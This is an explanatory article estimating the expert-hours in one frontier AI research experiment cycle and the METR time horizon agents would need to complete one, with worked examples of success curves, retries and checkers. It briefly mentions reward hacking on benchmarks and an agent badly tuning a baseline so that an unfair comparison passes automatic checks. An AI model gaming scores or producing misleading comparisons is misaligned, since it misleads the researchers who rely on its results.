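# How long a frontier AI research cycle takes, and when AI agents could complete one

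## What are a research experiment cycle and an AI time horizon?

Researchers at frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, make progress largely by running experiments. They form a hypothesis about how to train or use a model, test it in code and interpret the result. AI agents, which are language models that use tools to act on a computer over many steps, already do part of this work. Forecasters want to know when agents could carry out a whole experiment unaided, because automating AI research could sharply speed up AI progress and leave little time to prepare for the consequences.

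A research cycle is a single pass through an experiment. A common way to estimate when AI agents could complete one is to compare its length with the agents' time horizon, both measured in hours of skilled human work. The time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit evaluator, defined the measure in 2025 and has found that the best agents' horizons double every few months. A forecaster can use this trend to estimate when the horizon will reach the length of a research cycle. The estimate is sound only if both lengths count the same kind of hours, spent on the same kind of work.

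### One pass through an experiment

In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho broke the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI is a research institute that studies trends in AI, and O\*NET is a US government database of the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. The O\*NET entry for computer scientists was too vague for their purpose. It includes, for example, the task "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Their list has six categories, which follow the course of a piece of research. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the proposal, names them as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Denain, Kwon and Ho also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement. They worked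 from a literature review and brainstorming and call the result a first attempt, so the borders between categories are a matter of judgement.

Suppose a researcher suspects that training would be faster with a change to the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's internal numbers after each batch of data. The researcher first decides whether to pursue this idea over others and whether it deserves the computing time. Designing the experiment means defining "faster" (say, fewer steps to reach a given error), choosing a model small enough to train several times, and making sure the old optimiser is tuned as carefully as the new one. To build the experiment, the researcher writes the new rule into the training code, tries it on a tiny run, and finds the bugs. While the experiment runs, someone has to watch for crashed jobs and sudden jumps in error. Analysis means comparing the two sets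 of runs, checking whether the gap between them is larger than the gap between two runs of identical code, and drawing a conclusion, perhaps that the change helps, but only in small models. Finally, the researcher communicates the result in a memo to persuade colleagues to adopt the change or drop it.

A research cycle starts with a hypothesis and ends with an interpreted result, so it includes the design, build, run and analyse phases. The decide phase, which ends with a hypothesis, comes before the cycle, and the communicate phase comes after it. Epoch AI's "run" category includes monitoring an experiment's own jobs, maintaining large clusters and maintaining the servers that handle customer requests, but only the monitoring is part of the cycle.

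This boundary leaves out some of the work that is hardest to automate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. An agent might therefore complete research cycles well before it could choose which ones to start.

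A research project is a series of experiment cycles on one question, ending in a finding or method that others can use. A single cycle seldom settles much. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, gives some idea of how many cycles a result takes. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 documented steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about the effort behind these gains and separately had an AI model estimate it. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work for each one-percent gain in speed, an estimate METR regards as very uncertain. The contributors attributed most of that time to ideas that did not work. The 16 hours therefore probably cover several cycles, most of them failures, and are a poor guide to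 the length of one.

### Three clocks for the same work

Expert-hours are hours of active work by a skilled person who knows the field, excluding time spent waiting for computers. Calendar time is all the time from the hypothesis to the result, including nights, queues and training runs. An agent's running time is how long the agent takes to do the work itself.

These can differ widely for the same experiment. As an invented but typical example, suppose the optimiser test takes a researcher ten hours of work, spread over a week in which the training runs occupy the machines for three days. An agent that wrote the same code in forty minutes would still need three days for the runs on the same machines. In the speedrun, by contrast, a run takes under two minutes, while a one-percent gain takes about two working days of human work.

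A time horizon is measured in expert-hours, the time a human expert would need for a task, so a 10-hour horizon does not mean that an agent runs for 10 hours. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and need to look up less. METR does not publish exact running times because they depend heavily on the computing provider and the agent's setup. A long run also does not prove a long horizon, since an agent can spend a day on a problem that an expert would finish in an hour.

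METR's unit is close to expert-hours but probably not identical. METR records how long a person's attempt lasts, and an attempt at a machine-learning task presumably includes some minutes of watching a model train. This hardly matters for tasks of a few hours, but it matters a great deal for a research cycle with days of computer runs. The cycle's expert-hours, which exclude the waiting, are therefore the figure to compare with a time horizon.

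### The tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method with a suite of 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering problems that each take eight hours. The other 66 were single steps of a few seconds each. In one of the short tasks, the agent has to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data by rules inferred from examples takes just under an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by about thirty times, by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

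In January 2026 METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks and named this version Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Every task is self-contained, with a clear goal and a program that scores the result.

METR also requires a single task to be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A research cycle qualifies as one task because the code depends on the design and each unexpected result changes what the researcher does next. Under the same rule, running an experiment at fifty settings doesn't make the cycle fifty times as long.

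Even the RE-Bench problems, which look most like a research cycle, come with the goal already fixed. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model, which benchmarks cover, with coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code "without a clear criterion for success or failure". Witkin, who criticises the whole measure in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no task involves other autonomous agents, and few make the agent economise on a scarce resource or face consequences for its mistakes. METR has begun to widen the range of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated its measurements in November, and Newsroom America reports that the new version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

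### Timing people and testing agents

METR measures the length of each task by timing professionals it hires to do it. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. For the first suite of tasks, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which suits quantities that vary by multiples. For example, the geometric mean of two and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary average is five.

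People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR's averages exclude the failed attempts, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR nevertheless expects its times to be too long, because the people it hires know the field but not the project. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. An hour on METR's scale is thus an hour of a skilled newcomer's work, whereas a lab researcher estimating the length of a cycle is usually thinking of someone who knows the codebase well.

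METR also has few measured human times for tasks of about the lengths that matter most for research. It stopped people after eight hours and paid them extra for speed or success, according to the blog emptysqua.re. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR timed people on only 5.

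Agents get the same instructions and now attempt each task six times, down from eight in the original study, with a limit on computation and time. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task yields a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, which on RE-Bench is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours. Reviewers then check suspicious passes for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the task.

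### From passes and failures to a horizon

An agent usually passes most short tasks and fails most long ones. METR draws a smooth S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, through these results, with the logarithm of human time along the bottom, so that each doubling of task length covers the same distance. The formula is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

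Here $p$ is the predicted chance that the agent passes a task, $t$ is the length of the task in human time, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameter $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because when $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each agent, METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones so that no family dominates the fit.

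With natural logarithms the formula can be rearranged into something simpler. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, equal $(h/t)^{\beta}$. Take an invented agent with $h$ = 10 hours and $\beta$ = 1, so that the odds are just 10 divided by the length of the task:

| Task length (expert-hours) | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2.5 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
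| 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 40 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent's 50% horizon is 10 hours and its 80% horizon is 2.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between roughly 0.8 and 1. If a research cycle took 20 expert-hours and were otherwise like the tasks in the suite, this agent would complete it about a third of the time. An agent with the same $\beta$ would need a 50% horizon of 80 hours to complete it 80% of the time.

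These rates are averages, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Similarly, an agent with a horizon equal to the length of a research cycle might be dependable on some kinds of experiment and fail at others however many times it tried.

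Fitting the curve also requires results on both sides of the halfway point. Lee (2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*) explains that METR places an agent's ability between the tasks it can solve and the tasks it cannot, so once an agent solves some of the hardest tasks in the suite, few tasks remain to set an upper limit.

The formula also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting the line bend. They found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A research cycle of several hours or more falls on the straight part, where METR's formula does reasonably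 well, but the human times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates.

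## How many hours of expert work does one cycle take?

Published estimates of the work in a piece of AI research range from under three hours to several years, mostly because the pieces differ in size. Re-running an experiment that someone else has already coded is one step of a cycle. Speeding up a training program, with the goal and the measure of success fixed in advance, is close to one cycle. Rebuilding a whole paper takes many cycles, and some lab projects last most of a year. The estimates also differ in quality. Some come from timing people as they worked, but most of those tasks were short and done outside the labs. The figures for real lab projects come from researchers recalling past work, and a few estimates are guesses at how long a person would have taken.

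### Experts against the clock

RE-Bench, whose problems are also part of METR's task suite, has the most relevant human timings. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at its seven open-ended research-engineering problems. Most of the problems come with a program that scores the current solution, so an expert can have an idea, code it, run it and check the score, perhaps several times in a day. This is close to a research cycle, except that the expert doesn't have to decide what to measure.

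However, eight hours was the length of the session, and an open-ended problem has no natural end. RE-Bench shows that a skilled person can make progress on a small, well-specified problem in a working day, but not how long they would take to finish. In its 2024 comparison, agents did better than human experts on short time budgets, and the experts overtook them on longer ones. Those agents are long out of date, but the result suggests that the problems gave a person more than a few hours of worthwhile work.

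*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built by OpenAI, gave experts the larger task of replicating a recent machine-learning paper without the original code. A detailed rubric, written with one of the paper's authors, awards partial marks for correct code, successful runs and matching results. For the human baseline, eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning worked on four of the papers, with three attempts at each. They worked part-time over four weeks and logged their hours, but only the best attempt at each paper continued after the first week.

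On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, their best attempts averaged 41.4% of the marks. People scored little in the first hours, perhaps because they were still digesting the paper. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, was ahead at first but barely improved after its first hour, and the people passed it after 24 hours. o1 ended with 26.6% on the same papers.

Those 48 hours earned less than half the marks for a replication. At the same pace, a full one would have taken about 116 hours, although full marks may be out of reach, since even the original code would not earn them. The figure overstates active work because the timesheets included hours in which a machine ran experiments unattended. It also understates the expert time needed, because participants could use AI assistants, only the best of three attempts counted, and starting from a finished paper meant they spent no time on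 ideas that failed. Because a paper contains many experiments, PaperBench is a guide to how long a small project takes and only indirectly to how long a cycle takes.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an example closer to a single cycle. It gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "a miniature version of an experimental research loop", because the model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

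Anthropic warns against reading much into the multiples, which depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It gives the human figure as a calibration and doesn't describe a timed trial behind it. Still, like the RE-Bench sessions, the figure puts a tightly specified loop at about a working day or less. In both cases the researcher has almost no design or analysis to do. The outcome is a score or a running time, and nobody has to work out whether it answers the question.

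Running an experiment can take hours even when the code already exists. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, had five people with master's degrees in data science reproduce one result from each of 20 published papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Five of the 25 sessions without AI help hit the three-hour limit with no result. The unaided sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as those with an AI agent. Much of the difficulty was getting unfamiliar software to run, so a lab researcher who uses the same codebase every day would probably be quicker.

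METR's own task suite provides little evidence about tasks this long. It contains 96 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, with lengths based on successful human attempts, and only 27 of them take more than an hour, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

### What researchers say about their hours

For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Four of them had helped develop large language models at frontier labs or in leading open-source projects. The interviews predate agents that could do much of this work, so they describe research that people did largely by hand. This helps here because time horizons are also based on unaided human work.

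Six of the eight stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are vital, but their accounts suggest that these take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow. One estimated that debugging, counted as everything after the code first fails to work, takes about 70% of coding time, and expected a fairly complex training method to need about five rounds of it. Another said that with the worst bugs, the code runs without an error message but gives wrong numbers.

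The time the run phase takes depends on the scale of the experiment. Researchers who worked on small experiments barely mentioned it as a separate task. Those who ran large ones spent considerable effort dividing up the machines, watching for failures and restarting jobs. One kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments showing when each should run.

Owen asked interviewees how much of their work an agent would save if it could implement and run a well-defined experiment, and two gave rough figures. One said "hours or days in a multi-month project". The other said 60% of their time, and had spent at least a month implementing and testing different versions of sparse attention, a less compute-intensive way for a language model to relate the parts of a text to one another. Both answers can be right, because a long series can be made up of short experiments. Owen does not report how many versions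 the researcher tested, but eight in a month would take about 21 expert-hours each, and 20 would take about 8 hours each.

He also found that the loop is recursive. A researcher testing a new architecture gets an unexpected result, forms a hypothesis about its cause and designs a small experiment to check it, all before the original experiment is finished. Counting each of these inner loops as a cycle gives a length of an hour or less, while counting from the original hypothesis to its answer gives days. The outer loop is a better definition of a research cycle, since the inner loops mostly fix problems that come up along the way.

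The five current and former staff of leading AI companies interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) put more weight on computing time. In March 2024, Forethought, a research non-profit, asked them to imagine that each employee had 30 AI copies that each thought 30 times as fast as a person. Most named the running time of experiments as the main remaining constraint, and their guesses for the overall speedup of AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, despite the 900-fold increase in labour. For small experiments, though, they thought writing the code was usually the limit.

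Forethought also asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if no experiment ever had a bug. If removing bugs would make the work $s$ times as fast, bugs take up a fraction $1 - 1/s$ of the elapsed time, so the answers give a rough estimate of that share. One researcher expected a 5% speedup, which implies a share of about 5%. Another expected 30%, which implies 23%. A third said 1.5 to 2 times (33–50%), and the remaining two said 2 to 5 times (50–80%). The question was loose, since some of the researchers may have counted a misconceived experiment as a bug, and the answers refer to elapsed time instead of expert-hours. Still, the wide range suggests that two researchers at similar companies could run the same number of cycles and spend very different amounts of time on each.

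*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) breaks down by activity the hours spent on one small project, a study of whether AI systems can write good multiple-choice questions. The project took one researcher about 80 hours over ten days, even though AI agents wrote the content. Building and operating the data pipeline took 42 of those hours, framing the research question took eight, and checking and interpreting the output took another eight. The hours are approximate, and the project was very different from training a large model, but the pattern matches the interviews.

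More recent timings are harder to use because AI now does part of the work. Anthropic reports that writing code, running an experiment and producing the result now take its staff almost no time. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) estimates from message logs how long a person spent directing coding agents through a research competition and some follow-up work. The middle estimate is 24 hours, with a range of 7 to 60 depending on assumptions about reading speed. This covers only the time spent supervising, and the agents' work might have taken a person far longer.

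In 2024, Owen suggested measuring researchers' time directly, for instance by recording their screens. None of the figures here come from such a study of complete cycles inside a frontier lab. The closest substitutes are Anthropic's statements about its staff.

### What the expert-hours leave out

Expert-hours exclude waiting, which can be most of the cycle for large experiments. Suppose an experiment takes 20 expert-hours and three days of computer time. The researcher starts at 9 a.m. on Monday and works eight hours a day. Design takes three hours and coding and debugging take ten, so the run starts at 2 p.m. on Tuesday. The researcher spends two hours checking on the run before it ends at 2 p.m. on Friday. Analysis takes three hours on Friday afternoon and two on Monday morning, so the cycle ends at 11 a.m. on Monday.

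| What the count includes | Hours |
|---|---|
| The researcher's active work | 20 |
| Active work plus unattended computer time | 90 |
| All time from the first Monday to the second | 170 |

The middle row follows the rule on PaperBench's timesheets. A forecaster who mistook its figure for expert-hours would conclude that agents' time horizon had to double more than two extra times to reach the cycle's length.

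An agent that did the 20 hours of work in two would still need about 74 hours in total, so a tenfold speedup in the work would make the cycle only 2.3 times as fast. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), AI agents tried to improve other models by preparing data and training on it. Waiting, submitting and grading took 35–95% of the elapsed time in the runs with a time breakdown. People lose less time to waiting because they can start other experiments in the meantime. The researcher in the example has 22 working hours to spare that week, enough for a second cycle of the same size. So "it took a week" is weak evidence of how many expert-hours a cycle took, unless the person says what else they were doing.

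An experiment that refutes its hypothesis is a complete cycle with a useful result, so its hours belong in the count. Attempts that never produce a usable result need more care, because task lengths can leave out their hours. In HCAST, the main source of METR's tasks, 61% of the human attempts succeeded, and only those count towards a task's length. That is about 1.6 attempts per success, so if failures lasted as long as successes, a task with a listed length of ten hours would take about 16 hours of labour. Failed ideas also lengthen projects, as they did in the NanoGPT speedrun.

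Researchers also need time to learn a field and its code. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in experimental research, paid each of its 24 experts for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they started their task, although all of them already had directly related research experience. That much reading would lengthen a 20-hour cycle by 20–80%. A lab researcher can do this learning once and use it over many cycles, but an agent that begins each task with no memory of the last one has to repeat some of it every time. Researchers also learn by writing the code. One of Owen's interviewees thought researchers had to make each decision by hand to do good research on something new, because they need to remember those decisions when the results look wrong.

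A result from a small model may not hold at larger scale. Forethought's interviewees pointed out that some methods fail in small models and work in large ones. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not improve GPT-2 even though it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Promising results from small models can also be misleading. Checking a result with a large run adds another cycle to the project. That cycle may take few expert-hours to code, because researchers usually fix most bugs at small scale first, but it takes far more computer time and somebody has to organise the machines.

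### From a single step to several years

Anthropic's article also describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours by testing one setting at a time, and Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. In the same article, two researchers spent about a week on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and recovered roughly 23% of the possible gain. Claude also made more than 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors in Anthropic's service, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them.

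The table below converts such durations to hours by assuming one person working full-time on one thing, at eight hours a day, 40 a week, 167 a month and 2,000 a year. People divide their attention, so the figures converted from weeks and months are probably too high, while those for team projects may be too low.

| Source | Unit of research | Expert-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A single step** | | | |
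| Nadgir and colleagues | Re-running one published result with existing code | Up to 3; more in 5 of 25 sessions | Timed |
| *TasteVal* | Reading up on a field before a task | 4–16 | Set by the study's budget |
| Owen | Coding and running one well-defined experiment | "Hours or days" | Recalled in interview |
| **About one cycle** | | | |
| RE-Bench | A small research-engineering problem with a fixed goal | 8 (length of session) | Timed |
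| Anthropic | Making training code four times as fast | 4–8 | Assumed |
| Anthropic | Finding out why training jobs crash | 16–24 | Assumed |
| **Several cycles or a project** | | | |
| METR | A one-percent gain in the NanoGPT speedrun | About 16 | Recalled in interview, and estimated by an AI model |
| Starace and colleagues | 41% of the marks for replicating a paper | 48, including unattended runs | Timed |
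| *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* | A small study with AI assistance | About 80 | Approximate record |
| Anthropic | Two people on an open safety problem | About 80 | Timed to the nearest week |
| Owen | Versions of sparse attention | 167 or more | Recalled in interview |
| Forethought | One large capabilities project (8 months) | About 1,340 | Recalled in interview |
| **A programme of a year or more** | | | |
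| Anthropic | More than 800 fixes to a live service | About 8,000 | Assumed |

The assumed figures are the hardest to judge. Such guesses were fairly accurate in *APEX-Agents* (2026), which tested them on professional tasks in fields such as law and banking. Experts estimated that a sample of 96 tasks would take 1.70 hours each on average, and colleagues who then did the tasks needed 1.37, so the estimates were about a quarter too long. Nobody can assume the same accuracy for a job of several days with unknown bugs, let alone for four years of maintenance. The four-year figure is also for engineering, not research, so the table has no good estimate for a year-long research programme.

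### A range for one cycle and for a project

A reasonable estimate for one research cycle is 8 to 40 expert-hours, with about 20 as a middle value. This range is inferred from the table, and no source states it. The lower end is one working day, the length of the tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. A real cycle should take longer because it also includes designing a fair test and interpreting the result. On the other hand, a lab researcher already knows the code, which made a large difference when METR compared its contractors with its maintainers. The upper end is a work-week, which allows two or three days for coding and debugging, as in the crash investigation, and a day or two for design and analysis.

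Some cycles fall outside the range. Changing one setting in a familiar program and comparing two short runs may take an hour or two, while an experiment across thousands of chips can take a team weeks. If most of a lab's cycles are quick, the middle value is too high. The typical length is probably not much above 40 hours, since the researcher in the sparse-attention example got through several variants in about a month.

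For a research project, the same evidence suggests roughly 170 to 1,300 expert-hours, or one to eight work-months, with a middle value near 500 hours. This range is also an inference, and a weaker one, because each end comes from a single recollection and Forethought asked its interviewees to choose a project that had lasted at least a month, which ruled out short ones. Some projects fall outside the range. The question-writing study took 80 hours, and a team of three working full-time for eight months would put in about 4,000. At 20 hours a cycle, 500 hours would cover 25 cycles at most, and fewer in practice, because reading, planning and talking to colleagues also take time.

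## Does an agent need a time horizon as long as the cycle?

The required horizon is the time horizon, on METR's scale, that an agent would need to complete a research cycle unaided. The simplest assumption is that it equals the length of the cycle. It could be shorter, because people or programs can split a cycle into steps, check each one and retry the failures. It could also be longer, because real research is messier than benchmark tasks and labs need results that are right more than half the time. Each doubling of the required horizon delays the crossing date by one doubling time, so this assumption can matter more than the exact length of the cycle. The worked examples below use a 40-hour cycle, the upper end of the range estimated above.

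### The same length as the cycle

If a research cycle is much like METR's benchmark tasks, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete a 40-hour cycle about half the time.

The best argument for this answer is that an agent's measured time horizon already includes the benefit of planning, dividing up the work, testing each part and starting again, since the agent can do all of these during a benchmark task. A forecaster who shortens the required horizon because agents can split up their work may be counting that benefit twice. A shorter horizon is enough only if something outside the agent, such as an independent check on each step, adds to what the agent already does.

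### Splitting the cycle into steps

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that much of a researcher's work consists of tasks that take a person a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, and that these are within the time horizon of current agents. He also thinks that AI rarely advances through radical ideas, and that researchers mostly scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again.

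If Clark is right, agents can do a large part of AI research with time horizons far shorter than a research project. But someone, today usually a researcher, has to divide the research into short tasks, notice when one has gone wrong and decide what to do next. An agent working unaided would have to do this coordinating work too, and a list of tasks that take a few hours doesn't include it.

Suppose a 40-hour cycle consists of five 8-hour steps, all of which must succeed, and that the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed. The chance of completing the cycle is then the chance of completing one step, raised to the fifth power. For a 50% chance of completing the cycle, each step needs a success rate of $0.5^{1/5}$, or about 87%. For an 80% chance, each step needs about 96%.

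On METR's curve with a slope $\beta$ of 1, an agent needs a 54-hour horizon to succeed at 87% of 8-hour tasks. It needs only a 40-hour horizon to have a 50% chance of completing the whole cycle in one piece, so splitting the work does not by itself shorten the horizon it needs.

Checking and retrying each step can let an agent complete a cycle much longer than its time horizon. An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 60% of 8-hour tasks on the same curve, so it would complete five in a row only 8% of the time. With a checker that accepts all correct work and rejects all faulty work, and up to three tries at each step, all three tries would fail only 6.4% of the time ($0.4^3$). Each step would then succeed about 94% of the time, and the whole cycle about 72%. The agent would average 1.56 tries per step, so retries would add about 56% to its work. To reach 72% in a single attempt at the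 whole cycle, it would need a horizon of about 100 hours.

### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

These figures depend on how success falls with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler rule than METR's curve. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

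$$p = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's explanation was that a task is a long chain of small subtasks, and that agents fail the whole task if they fail any one of them, because they are bad at recovering from mistakes.

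Under this rule, dividing a task into steps doesn't change an agent's chance of completing it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours succeeds at 87% of 8-hour steps, so it completes five of them in a row half the time. The rule also implies that the 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

Ord checked this ratio against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had then measured. Its 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is much further off, at 0.09. Using its first suite of tasks, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. With the same 50% horizon and a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. The model would then have a 94% chance of completing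 a 27-minute task, rather than 80%.

An agent that completes half of five-hour tasks but fails a fifth of half-hour ones seems to be good at some kinds of task and bad at others, whatever their length. It is probably not failing at random over time. But METR's estimates for a single model are noisy, and the 80% figure comes from a fitted curve, so one model's ratio of 50% to 80% time horizons can't establish this.

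By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord had stopped assuming a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, in which a number $k$ sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if $k$ is 1, falls if $k$ is smaller and rises if $k$ is larger. $k$ was below 1 for every AI model and near 0.6 for most. It was about 0.37 for people, so their success falls off more slowly than an agent's as tasks get longer. A value of 0.6 would still put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about 44 minutes, and Ord wrote that Opus 4.5's results puzzled him.

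A falling failure rate would count against splitting the cycle, because giving each step to a fresh agent would mean going through the riskiest period, the start of a task, five times. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we can't tell from METR's curve whether the rate falls. The rate could be constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others of the same length. Agents would then tend to fail early on the hard tasks, leaving mostly easy ones still running, so the average rate would fall over time. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant rate on tasks of mixed difficulty, the fitted $k$ was 0.53.

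Repeated runs of the same task contain more information, and Zhao used them to estimate $k$ within tasks. For the five most capable models in METR's first data release, the results suggested that the rate rises. The evidence is weaker in the second release, where the result disappears if the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on. The analysis also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. If long tasks are instead harder per hour, the analysis would produce the same numbers.

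Whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task greatly affects the result of splitting it up. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task, and a fresh copy does each of five equal steps with no checks. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of completing all five stays at 50%. With a falling rate ($k$ of 0.6), it drops to 27%. With a rising rate ($k$ of 2, close to Zhao's median for the most capable models in the second release), it increases to 87%. METR's data can't show which case applies, because they never include the same task at more than one length. Zhao points to controlled experiments that vary a task's length as a more direct test.

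The next table gives the 50% horizon an agent would need for the 40-hour cycle under three versions of the curve. The last column uses the slope of 0.58 implied by Opus 4.5's two horizons. In the rows with steps, each step counts as an ordinary 8-hour benchmark task.

| How the agent does the cycle | Success wanted | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, slope 1 | METR's curve, slope 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
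| In one piece | 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| In one piece | 80% | 124 hours | 160 hours | 428 hours |
| Five steps, no checks | 50% | 40 hours | 54 hours | 208 hours |
| Five steps, no checks | 80% | 124 hours | 175 hours | 1,570 hours |
| Five steps, perfect checker, three tries | 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Five steps, perfect checker, three tries | 80% | 13 hours | 15 hours | 23 hours |

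With a perfect checker, the agent needs a horizon not much longer than one step, and the choice of curve hardly matters. Without checks, the steps need success rates of 87–96%, and METR's data barely constrain that part of the curve. Ord illustrates the uncertainty with a Weibull distribution, which fits the data about as well as METR's curve but gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long.

### Retries and checks in practice

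The last two rows of the table assume that every try is independent and that the checker never makes a mistake, but neither is true of current agents.

An agent tends to get the same result each time it tries a task. In METR's data, all of an agent's runs at a given task have the same outcome 83% of the time, according to Nguyen and Fithian, against about 60% if the runs were independent. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 45% of steps, always fails at 25%, and has an even chance on each try at the other 30%. Its average success rate is still 60%. With three tries and a perfect checker, however, it completes each step only 71% of the time and the five-step cycle 18% of the time, instead of the 72% expected if tries were independent. More tries barely help, because the agent always fails at some steps. A different model or approach might help more.

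Checking is harder in research than in most software work. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, and a training script's speed is easy to time. But if the agent in the optimiser experiment described earlier tunes the old optimiser badly, the new one will look faster. The code will still run, the tests will pass and repeated runs will agree, so automatic checks won't reveal the mistake. A reviewer has to work out whether the comparison was fair, which takes some of the same judgement as designing the experiment.

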